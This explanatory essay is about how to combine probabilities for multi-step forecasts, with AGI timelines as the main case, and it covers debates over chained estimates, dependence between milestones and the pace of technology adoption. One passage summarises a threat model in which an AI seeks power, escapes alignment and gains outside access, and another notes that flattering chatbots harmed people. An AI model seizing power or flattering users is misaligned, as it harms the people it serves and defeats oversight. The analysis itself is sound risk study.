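Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the steps were separate requirements. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a clever enough AI can manage with clumsy robots. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by calculating the chance that all five will be. If the quantities are independent and symmetrically distributed, each with an even chance of being above its own average, all five are above average about 3% of the time. Their sum is above average half the time,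 because a high value can offset a low one.

Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano said that this did not help, and he is right about his own example, where even perfect conditional probabilities would give 3%. That is the chance of completing every listed step, and the event could also happen without some of them. It is less clear how much of the paper this criticism affects. Christiano withdrew part of it when he saw that the step about running costs allows for AI far more efficient than a brain. The step about chips is also met if AI needs very few of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had therefore included some of the trade-offs within individual steps.

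Another commenter thought two of the steps were unnecessary, AI learning faster than people and a huge expansion of chips and power. Sanders replied that he couldn't be 100% certain of either. But a forecaster can doubt that a step will happen and still think AGI could arrive without it. Removing both steps raises the estimate to about 2.2% (own calculation).

Christiano also objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used one piece of evidence several times. They had cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that the algorithms would be ready, and again as a reason to doubt that AI would learn quickly. They also believed that matching a brain takes far more computing power than any car carries. Any one of these obstacles could explain the slow progress, so the cars are not independent evidence for each. He estimated that if driving uses a tenth of the brain, even a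 remarkably efficient AI would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second on the paper's assumptions, while existing cars had about 10¹⁴. On those assumptions, the cars' poor performance should not have been much of a surprise. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his mind. He replied that the cars were still much worse than people at learning new areas and handling rare situations.

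He was more willing to change the estimate of how much computing the brain does. He said he could be persuaded to lower it by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% for running costs. That would raise the final estimate to between about 0.65% and 0.9% (own calculation).

Erich Grunewald, another commenter, noted that the paper has a separate step for how war might harm progress but none for how it might help. For example, governments in a conflict over Taiwan might spend heavily on AI. When Sanders asked how likely this was, Grunewald guessed at a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, or higher if the invasion came by 2030. Christiano similarly argued that the 70% for war was really an adjustment for one possible cause of delay, rather than an event in a sequence, and that a fair estimate would also adjust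 for things that could speed progress up.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, calculated how much this could matter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave about a 1% chance that the five technical steps would succeed if nothing derailed them, and about a 38% chance of avoiding derailment. Ngo added three events that could put the world back on track: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superhuman AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods the field with money. He gave each a 5% chance, so that at least one happens about 14% of the time. The total becomes:

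0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = about 14%

This is more than thirty times the original figure. Even at 1% each, the three events raise that figure to about 3%. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had not assigned these scenarios an explicit probability, and that anyone who did would get much higher numbers. He called doing so very reasonable.

Ngo's calculation is generous in assuming that a world that gets back on track will reach transformative AGI without having to avoid a war or a pandemic. If such worlds face the same 62% chance of derailment as any other, the total falls to about 6% (own calculation). Ngo also admitted that, on the paper's own numbers, most worlds that are off track would miss the deadline by decades, so it would take a larger shock to put them back on track than to derail a world that is on track. His objection still stands, because a chain made only of steps and setbacks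 leaves out chance events that could help.

Ngo and Grunewald both found steps whose probabilities did not seem to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The estimate for war depended heavily on Taiwan, but Taiwan would matter less if the world had already built enough chip factories to satisfy an earlier step. Heavy regulation would slow progress in algorithms and hardware, so a world in which both had succeeded was probably not heavily regulated. Grunewald noticed that the estimate for economic depression was based on the historical rate, though a world about to automate nearly all work would hardly have an ordinary economy. Ngo also argued that if the technical steps succeeded only just before 2043, little time would remain for anything to disrupt them.

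Sanders explained that the last five steps gave the chance that a disaster at any point before 2043, not just after the first five steps, would stop a world that would otherwise have succeeded. He accepted that the estimate for Taiwan might rely too much on where factories stood in 2023. He would not assume that AGI could help build the chips needed for the first AGI, because he thought that reversed the order of events, but he said the estimates did allow for help from earlier, weaker AI. These corrections are worth making, but they can't change the result much. Even with no chance of derailment, the estimate rises only to 1.1%, the probability of the technical steps alone.

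Sanders and Christiano agreed that their main disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. Christiano expected automated research to shorten the path to AGI dramatically. Sanders imagined a company with 400 employees automating half their work. He thought the resulting output of 800 people would be useful but not revolutionary, because the company would still need chips and time for its experiments.

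One reader used two steps instead of the paper's ten. The reader thought it hard to justify less than a 10% chance of strong pressure to develop AGI, or less than a 10% chance of success given such an effort. Multiplying these minimums gives 1%, more than twice the paper's estimate. Sanders put the first probability at 100%. A consistent forecaster would have to get the same answer from both methods, though the comparison doesn't prove that two steps are better than ten.

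### Several routes to one outcome

When an event can happen in several ways, a forecaster needs the probability that at least one of them succeeds. The easiest way to find it is to work out the probability that they all fail and subtract that from 1. If the routes are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

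Mathematicians write this as 1 − ∏(1 − p), where ∏ means "multiply the terms together". If four independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. If the four always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 30%. It can never be higher than the sum of the separate probabilities.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion could come about in many ways. When Muehlhauser invited comments on their paper in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, one reader new to the subject could not see how the discussion led to the conclusion that there was a significant probability of AI within the century. Another wanted them to replace that phrase with a probability distribution over time. Both comments point to a weakness in arguing from many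 possible routes, since a list of routes doesn't give a probability until someone estimates how likely each one is and what they have in common.

What they have in common was the subject of Kruel's objection that different routes share requirements. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence make a convenient example, with invented numbers. Suppose that every route requires civilisation to remain stable and to permit the research for long enough, and that this has a 60% chance. If it happens, AI has a 40% chance of reaching superhuman intelligence by some date, links between people and machines have a 30% chance, and biological improvement has a 20% chance, all independently. All three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 33.6%, so at least one succeeds with probability 66.4%. The shared requirement multiplies this result:

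0.6 × 0.664 = about 40%

The same numbers give very different answers to someone who combines them wrongly.

| Way of combining the numbers | Result (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| Shared requirement, then at least one route | 40% |
| Shared requirement, then AI only | 24% |
| Shared requirement, then all three routes, as if each were a stage | 1.4% |
| At least one route, with no shared requirement | 66% |
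| Each route multiplied by 60% first, then treated as independent | 45% |

The last row uses the correct overall probability for each route (24%, 18% or 12%), but the calculation wrongly allows the shared requirement to fail for one route and hold for another. The shared requirement has a 60% probability, so extra routes could never raise the correct result above 60%, as with the reasons to shop in Kruel's example.

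People can misuse lists of routes in the same way as lists of stages. Suppose an event has ten far-fetched routes, each with a true probability of 1%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%. Someone who feels that no estimate can reasonably go below 5% will give each route 5% and get about 40% instead (own calculation). A post on the forum where Sanders answered his critics called this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Its author rarely saw people do the calculation openly. More often, they say that the case for something is "disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a high number.

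Kaufman had made a version of this mistake himself. His first estimate for cryonics had so many categories for "other" problems that the chance of failing for an unnamed reason reached 75%, and he later corrected it. He also gave the example of someone who puts the chance of their country going to war at 50% but, when asked separately, gives 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the separate answers imply that the chance of war is above 50%.

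Kaufman's list of problems was also his chain of stages, since cryonics succeeds only if every step goes right. The same is true of any long chain of required steps, so a forecaster who lowers the probability that they all succeed also raises the probability that at least one fails.

Any claim can be written as a set of alternatives or as a series of requirements. Take an event with a 20% chance and an unrelated coin toss. The event can happen with heads or with tails, and these two possibilities have a 10% chance each, which add up to 20%. The event also happens exactly when "the event happens or the coin lands heads" and "the event happens or the coin lands tails" are both true. The first statement has a 60% chance of being true, and if it is true, the second has a one-third chance, which gives 20% when multiplied. The event is the same in both descriptions, so the choice of description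 is no reason to call it likely or unlikely.

Arguments about dangerous AI often mix the two forms. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that disaster can come about in many ways because avoiding it requires many things to go right. A writer who replied to him treated disaster from any one AGI project as a chain of four steps. The AI must have goals that give it reason to seize power, its makers must fail to align it with human aims, it must get access to the outside world, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. The writer gave these steps probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, each conditional on the ones before, which multiply to 5.25% for the first project. But there would be many projects, and any one of them could cause disaster. The writer expected later projects to be safer and their outcomes to be closely related, and put the overall risk at about 25%. Five independent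 projects at 5.25% each would give roughly the same risk (own calculation).

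## The case that milestones reached years apart leave time to adapt

Yudkowsky, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and their critics argued about how likely it is that every milestone will happen. Other writers care more about how far apart the milestones will be, because long gaps would give people time to adapt to each one before the next.

### Why the last arrival matters most

Suppose a transition needs five developments that don't influence one another. Each has about a 5% chance of happening each year until it happens, so the average wait for each is 20 years. These waiting times are exponentially distributed.

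While all five developments are still to come, any of them could arrive first, so the average wait for the first is a fifth of the 20-year average for a particular one, or 4 years. Four developments then remain, and the average wait for the next is 20/4, or 5 years. The average wait keeps growing as fewer developments remain.

| Arrival | Average wait since the previous one | Average date (own calculation) |
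|---|---|---|
| First | 4 years | Year 4 |
| Second | 5 years | Year 9 |
| Third | 6.7 years | Year 16 |
| Fourth | 10 years | Year 26 |
| Fifth | 20 years | Year 46 |

Each development has a 63% chance of arriving within 20 years, and at least one of them almost certainly will. The chance that all five arrive by then is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. On average, about three of the five will have arrived by year 20, so people would see a great deal of progress while at least one development was probably still to come.

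The transition can't happen until the last of the five developments arrives, so speeding up the others has a limited effect. If four of the five had an average wait of 5 years instead of 20, the average date of the last arrival would fall only from year 46 to about year 23. Even if those four happened immediately, it would still be year 20 (own calculation).

The gaps in the table are averages, and actual gaps vary a lot. There is a 39% chance that at least two of the five developments arrive within a year of each other (own calculation). The developments would also arrive closer together if a common cause, such as a surge of investment, affected several of them.

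Milestones reached years apart help people adapt only if each one has noticeable effects of its own. If they worked like the digits of a combination lock, which stays shut until the last one is right, people would notice little change for decades and then a great deal at once. People who expect a gradual transition think AI is different, because weaker systems already do useful work and cause some harm.

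### Intelligence without experience

In a July 2026 interview about how forecasts of AI go wrong, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, listed 14 common mistakes, including the assumption that AI's abilities will all arrive together. Recent progress had been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem many times, check each answer and learn from what worked. Few other activities offer such a check, and an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

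Ord also thought that even a superintelligent machine might not be ready for most senior jobs. He compared it to an extraordinarily bright graduate, who could get an entry-level job in any field but wouldn't be put in charge of Apple. Running a large company takes knowledge of its culture, relationships with other people, and experience of conflicts and economic cycles. He guessed that a superintelligent machine would need between six months and 20 years to become as competent as senior staff, and that this lag would vary by job. Many copies of an AI could shorten the lag by pooling their experience, but they couldn't gain experience of events that hadn't happened yet.

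Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used a similar point about the pace of learning to argue that AI would miss their deadline. Ord's version implies that different jobs would change at different times. It is less reassuring about AI that can do damage without a senior job, and Ord had no measurements to support his range.

He valued gradual progress because it lets people learn from mistakes they can survive. People encountered weak cars and guns before powerful ones, and the harm the early ones did led to safer designs and better rules. If AI made five years' progress in one year, the moderate failures that would have served as warnings might not happen.

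In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord estimated when AI will become transformative. By this he meant AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a different threshold for "transformative AGI", which depends on whether AI can do nearly all valuable work and at what cost. Ord's median date was 2038. He gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive between 3 and 100 years from the time of writing, and about a 20% chance that it would arrive within five years.

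He gave such a wide range mainly because well-informed people still disagreed. He added that many of them were less certain than their reputations suggested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he left a 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

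A wide range of dates for a milestone expresses uncertainty about when it will happen, and isn't evidence of a long gap between milestones. A forecaster could be certain that two milestones will arrive on the same day and still not know to within a century when that day will be. The case for long gaps therefore has to rest on Ord's arguments about experience and uneven abilities, or on evidence about how slowly people take up new technology.

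### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people would adopt AI slowly. They distinguished between inventing new AI methods, such as large language models, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each happens at its own speed, and they expected AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant.

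They later divided adoption into two parts. Individuals have to learn how to use a product, and then organisations, laws and business models may have to change, which usually requires many people to agree. In slides for a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor described a "long causal chain" between an improvement in AI and its effects on society. They argued that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives companies and governments many opportunities to intervene along the way. Their argument fits a medical chatbot better than an AI that does research inside the company that built it, because in that case development and use are the same activity.

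As an example of slow uptake, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. But use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically between kinds of model, so a change to one product removed much of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that AI lacks a waiting period that earlier technologies had. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become affordable, and many practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still take years to change.

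Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the argument in November 2026 with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but thought human and organisational change would do more to set the pace of its effects. They rejected the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. They also disagreed with people who want to keep existing institutions as they are and make the technology fit them.

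Their example was medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. These delays are a reason to doubt that AI will rapidly cure most diseases, but Kapoor and colleagues also wanted to ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, perhaps partly by computer simulation, and whether regulators should work differently. There is some tension in this position, because reducing the obstacles would bring the benefits sooner but leave people less time to adapt.

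### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan's slides used the electrification of factories as a historical analogy. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) traced this history through the writings of engineers and factory owners of the time. Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

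Before electric motors, most factories had a single steam engine or water wheel that turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use. At first, owners who bought electric motors replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. The last stage was a separate motor for every machine. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines, because separate motors needed several times as much total capacity as a shared one.

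Grouping machines typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%, but this saved little money because fuel was usually only 0.5% to 3% of costs. The more important gains came once each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and install cranes where the shafts had been. Many reported output gains of 20% to 30% or more from the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Across American manufacturing, output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

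David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attributed the acceleration in productivity to a new way of running factories built around electricity, not to the technology alone. In an earlier passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) blamed the delay on the slow electrification of factories, which he put down to the poor return on replacing what they already had. The useful motor was an early milestone, but the surge in productivity had to wait for a later one, the redesigned factory.

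This is good evidence that an important invention can take about 40 years to have its full effect. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it is one case and other technologies have moved faster. David noted in 1990 that computers had spread more quickly than electric power had at a comparable stage. AI might also help firms reorganise themselves around it, which electric motors could not do.

### Ways of adapting

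Before electrification, factory drive belts ran through holes in the floors and walls, and fire could spread through the same holes. Electric power made the holes unnecessary, and many manufacturers paid lower fire insurance premiums after converting. Insurers could similarly charge less for safer uses of AI, but they need some experience of what goes wrong to set a sensible price. Weaker systems can provide that experience if they arrive well before stronger ones.

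Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that existing malpractice liability, professional codes and rules for medical devices discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they used chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Far more used AI for routine work such as transcribing notes. Slow adoption in diagnosis gives courts and regulators time to decide who is responsible for a mistake before AI makes many decisions without a doctor.

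For workers, Narayanan recommended that governments invest in whatever becomes more valuable as automation increases, including training and a general understanding of AI. Retraining people too early also has drawbacks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised that people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. A country that followed this advice would have adapted to a change that had not happened. Narayanan cited projections that the profession would instead grow for decades.

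Technology can provide defences. Ord was interested in how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement to limit AI. One idea is to build chips that report their location and stop working if somebody blocks the signal. He thought people gave up on such problems too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were giving up nuclear bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thought ideas like this come only after people have worked on a problem for a long time.

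Ord also thought that forecasters underestimate changes in moral norms. Many intellectuals supported eugenics between 1880 and 1920, and he thought they would be astonished to learn that scientists later gained the means to alter future generations and mostly chose not to use it. He attributed this restraint more to a change in what people wanted than to inspections. He hoped for a similar norm against building AI whose reasoning people cannot read, and thought AI companies already seemed reluctant to build it. He argued that such a norm becomes harder to break the longer it lasts.

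### How often technology jumps ahead

People would have much less time to adapt if AI suddenly moved far ahead of its trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measured such jumps by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. For example, a jump in the strength of chess programs in 2007 equalled a little over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed to be rare on the measures that people care about. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it had not finished looking.

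AI Impacts considered several reasons why AGI might be an exception, including that its developers could quickly run a huge number of copies. The group replied that nearly all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to many computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore make an existing jump matter more, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

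Another possible reason is that an AI has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answered that people can usually start using a new technology alongside human workers rather than replacing them in a single step. The group also considered whether early versions of AGI might be useless, as half a word processor would be, so that the milestones would bring no benefit until all of them were reached. It thought this unlikely, partly because human minds are useful despite being far from perfect.

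Milestones could be close together even if jumps are rare, because smooth progress can also be very fast. AI Impacts acknowledged that an intelligence explosion might not count as a jump by its definition, since each step could be only a little faster than the last. The difference would hardly matter to people living through it. The group was unconvinced by the arguments for a jump but considered the question open.

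### Whether people use the time

A gap between milestones helps only if it is longer than the time people need to adjust. In the example with five independent developments, suppose people need a fixed number of years to adjust after each one.

| Years needed after each development | Chance that all four gaps are long enough | Chance that the last gap is long enough (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
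| 1 | 61% | 95% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% |
| 5 | 8% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 61% |

Although the whole sequence takes 46 years on average, a society that needs five years to adapt to each milestone will very probably fall behind at some point. It still has a good chance of getting five years before the last milestone, which completes the transition.

Some institutions take much longer than five years to change. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They offered this as a reason to expect that AI will be adopted slowly, but it is also a reason to expect that institutions will be slow to adapt to AI. An institution that is slow to approve AI delays only those who need its approval, so a regulator can hold up a hospital's use of a new system but not a fraudster's.

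In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described what they considered the median outcome and gave no probabilities. They later wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself. If they were wrong, they expected to be completely rather than slightly wrong.

They did not think people could use the time to prepare for each effect of AI, because nobody can predict most of them. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some people had surprised most observers, while widely predicted problems such as AI manipulating elections had not appeared by 2025. They therefore favoured resilience, the ability to respond to many kinds of trouble, including unexpected ones. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI, and wrote that institutions needed serious reform. Noema's *What Humanity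 Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) similarly contrasts the detailed plans for building and aligning more capable AI with the lack of discussion about preparing society for it.

Ord worried that politicians would use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suited them. If some experts thought a volcano might erupt within a year and others expected it to take ten, a nearby town would need both an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a later one. He thought governments were paying too little attention to the possibility that transformative AI would arrive very soon, and he could not rule out that it would come within nine months.

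A slow transition can also go badly. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI, as a normal technology, to bring the usual problems of earlier technologies, such as inequality. They also thought that in competitive fields such as law, AI could help each side produce more work without making society better off. Ord pointed out that if transformative AI came in 2035, unemployment might already be above 10%, and China might have invaded Taiwan. By then, people who had warned about catastrophic risks from AI might have lost much of their influence because the dramatic changes they had predicted had not yet happened.

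## How dependence between milestones changes the estimate

Yudkowsky and several of his critics agreed that forecasters should multiply conditional probabilities and that people find this hard. They did not work out the size of the error from multiplying separate estimates instead. If five milestones each have a 60% chance, the chance of reaching all five could be anything from 0 to 60%, depending on how the milestones affect one another.

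### Two milestones

Suppose milestone A has probability p and milestone B has probability q. If they are independent, the probability of both is pq. If they are not, a second term corrects for the link between them:

P(A and B) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between the two events. It is 0 if they are independent, positive if one makes the other more likely, and negative if one makes the other less likely. The formula comes from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If we code each event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the covariance of A and B is P(A and B) − pq, and their standard deviations are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Substituting these into the definition and rearranging gives the formula.

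Suppose milestones A and B have probabilities p and q, both 0.6. The square root of p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is then 0.24. At a correlation of 0, the chance of both milestones is 36%. A correlation of 0.5 adds half of 0.24, or 12 percentage points, which makes it 48%. At a correlation of 1, either both happen or neither does, so the chance is 60%. A correlation of 0.5 means that B's chance rises from 60% to 80% once A has happened, since 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48. Most people will find this conditional chance easier to judge than a correlation.

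Dependence matters less when one milestone is nearly certain. If A has a 90% chance and B has a 30% chance, the chance of both is 27% if they are independent and at most 30% however they are related. The correlation between them cannot exceed about 0.22 (own calculation).

The probability that three or more milestones all happen depends on more than their individual probabilities and the correlation between each pair. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, where A is heads on the first, B is heads on the second, and C is that the coins match. Every pair of these events is independent, so a forecaster who checked only the pairs and assumed full independence would estimate a 12.5% chance that all three happen. The actual chance is 25%, because all three happen whenever both coins land heads. If C is instead that the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but all three can never happen.

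### The widest possible range

In 1935 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived limits on a conjunction that hold however the events depend on one another. For n events, these Fréchet bounds are:

max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ smallest p

Here Σp is the sum of the individual probabilities. The upper limit holds because the milestones can't all be more likely to happen together than the least likely one is to happen at all. The lower limit comes from adding up the probabilities of failure. Five milestones that are each 90% likely each fail in 10% of possible futures. If no two ever failed in the same future, the failures would cover 50% of futures, and all five milestones would happen in the rest. Any overlap between the failures leaves more futures in which everything succeeds. The chance of all five is therefore between 50% and 90%, and it is 59% if they are independent.

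If five milestones each have a 60% probability, their 40% chances of failure add up to 200%, enough for at least one milestone to fail in every possible future. The probability that all five happen could be as low as 0, and it can be at most 60%. If the milestones are independent, it is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, much closer to the bottom of the range than the top. A forecaster who has only estimated each milestone separately, however carefully, has therefore said very little about whether all five will happen.

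### A common cause

Suppose that investment in AI research is equally likely to stay high or to collapse. If it stays high, each of the five milestones has a 90% chance. If it collapses, each has a 30% chance. Each still has a 60% chance overall, so a forecaster who looks at them one at a time will not notice the difference. If nothing else connects the milestones, the chance of all five is:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = about 30%

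This is nearly four times the 7.8% for independent milestones. Almost all of that probability comes from the worlds with high investment, where all five milestones happen 59% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the other worlds.

The result depends heavily on how much difference the common cause makes.

| Chance of each milestone in the better half of worlds | Chance in the worse half | Chance of all five (own calculation) |
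|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

Correlation between the milestones is not enough to show that a low estimate is badly wrong. If good and bad conditions raise or lower each milestone's probability by only ten percentage points, the estimate rises from about 8% to 10%.

A common cause also makes it more likely that none of the milestones will happen. The chance that all five fail is 1% if they are independent, but 8% in the investment example, because a collapse tends to stop all of them. Positive dependence therefore raises the probability that every requirement in a chain is met, but lowers the probability that at least one of several routes succeeds.

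A criminal trial in England showed how serious the mistake can be. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, who had died suddenly about a year apart. According to Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy*, a paediatrician told the court that about one baby in 8,500 in families like hers died without explanation. He squared this probability and concluded that two such deaths would happen about once in 73 million cases. But unexplained infant deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings. If a first death raised the chance of a second to one in 100 (an invented figure), two deaths would happen once in 850,000 cases, about 85 times as often as he said. A court overturned the conviction in 2003, after Clark had spent three years in prison.

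### Learning from early successes

When milestones share a cause, reaching one is evidence about the rest. In the investment example, the first milestone happens in 90% of the worlds with high investment and 30% of the worlds without it. A forecaster who sees it happen should raise the chance that investment is high from 50% to 75%. That makes the chance of the second milestone 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. If the second also happens, the third has an 84% chance. The fourth and fifth have chances of 88% and 89%, in each case if all the earlier milestones have happened.

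0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.88 × 0.89 = about 30%

The chain rule must give the same answer as averaging over the two kinds of world. But to use it, a forecaster has to assign a probability of nearly 90% to a milestone that looked only 60% likely at the start.

The same thing happens when a forecaster doesn't know how hard the stages are. Suppose that every stage in a series has the same chance of success, and that the forecaster considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The first stage then has an even chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out what to expect next. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If every stage so far has succeeded, the chances for six stages are:

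1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7

A forecaster who gave each of the six stages an even chance and treated them as independent would give the whole series a chance of 1/64, or 1.6%. The other forecaster agrees about each stage considered alone but gives the whole series a 14% chance. The gap between their estimates widens after four successes. The forecaster who started at 14% now gives the last two stages a 5/6 × 6/7, or 71%, chance, while the one who assumes independence still gives them 25%. When Donald Trump had passed four of Nate Silver's six stages, the market price was about 75%.

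The close match with the market is partly luck, since a uniform prior suits someone who knows nothing about elections. A forecaster who knew more beforehand should change the estimate less after a few successes. For example, a forecaster who had already watched 18 similar stages, nine of which succeeded, would start at 2.8% for all six stages by Laplace's rule and reach only 35% after four successes (own calculation).

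Laplace warned against using his rule of succession where people know how something works. Applied to 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he wrote that anyone who understood the cause of sunrise should be far more confident. AI milestones are also different tasks rather than repeated attempts at the same one. Inventing a new algorithm is some evidence that researchers can invent the next one, but much weaker evidence that a country can build enough power stations.

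For any particular pair of milestones, a forecaster has to decide how much reaching one would reveal about the chance of reaching the other. This can range from everything, as when the first jelly bean from a jar of a single colour settles the colour of the rest, to nothing, as when a coin known to be fair lands heads a hundred times in a row and the next toss is still even odds.

### When progress creates its own obstacles

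Some milestones make others less likely. If A and B each have a 60% chance and a correlation of −0.5, the chance of both is 24%, compared with 36% if they were independent. The chance of both can't fall below 20%, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.67.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders built negative dependence into their ten steps because they expected progress towards AGI to provoke regulation and war. They also thought that a superintelligent machine too expensive for ordinary work might advise people to slow down. If progress does make war more likely, a forecaster who used the historical risk of war would overestimate the probability of the whole chain.

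The investment example can include an obstacle of this kind. Replace the fifth milestone with avoiding a war that would stop progress, and again give it a 60% chance overall. But suppose that fast progress provokes conflict, so that the chance of avoiding war is 40% if investment stays high and 80% if it collapses. The chance that the four milestones happen and the world avoids war is:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.8 = about 13%

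This probability is less than half the 30% for five milestones that all benefit from investment, but above the 7.8% for independent ones. A real chain usually includes both kinds of dependence, so nobody can tell from its length alone whether multiplying separate estimates gives too low an answer.

The order of the steps can also make dependence easier or harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that changing the order of their steps might sometimes make more sense, for example by asking whether the world would build enough chip factories if nothing derailed progress. P(A) × P(B given A) always equals P(B) × P(A given B), so a consistent forecaster gets the same answer in any order. A forecaster who finds it easier to imagine progress without a war than a war caused by progress can therefore estimate the chance of war first.

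### A shared deadline

A deadline makes stages depend on one another even when nothing else does. Suppose five stages have to happen one after another, and each takes four years on average. Once a stage begins, its chance of finishing in the next year is always the same, regardless of how long it or the earlier stages have taken. A single stage has a 99.3% chance of taking less than 20 years. Multiplying that chance across all five stages gives 97%, but the chance of finishing all five within 20 years is 56%.

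The mistake is to give every stage the full 20 years, when all five have to share them. If such stages followed one another without end, an average of five would finish in 20 years. The number that finish follows what mathematicians call a Poisson distribution, so the chance of finishing at least five is 1 minus the chances of finishing none, one, two, three or four:

1 − e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6 + 5⁴/24) = about 56%

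The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster allows for the time that earlier stages use up. The chances that each stage finishes before the deadline, given that the earlier ones did, are 99%, 97%, 91%, 84% and 76% (own calculation). The stages are equally hard, and the later ones have lower chances only because less time is left for them.

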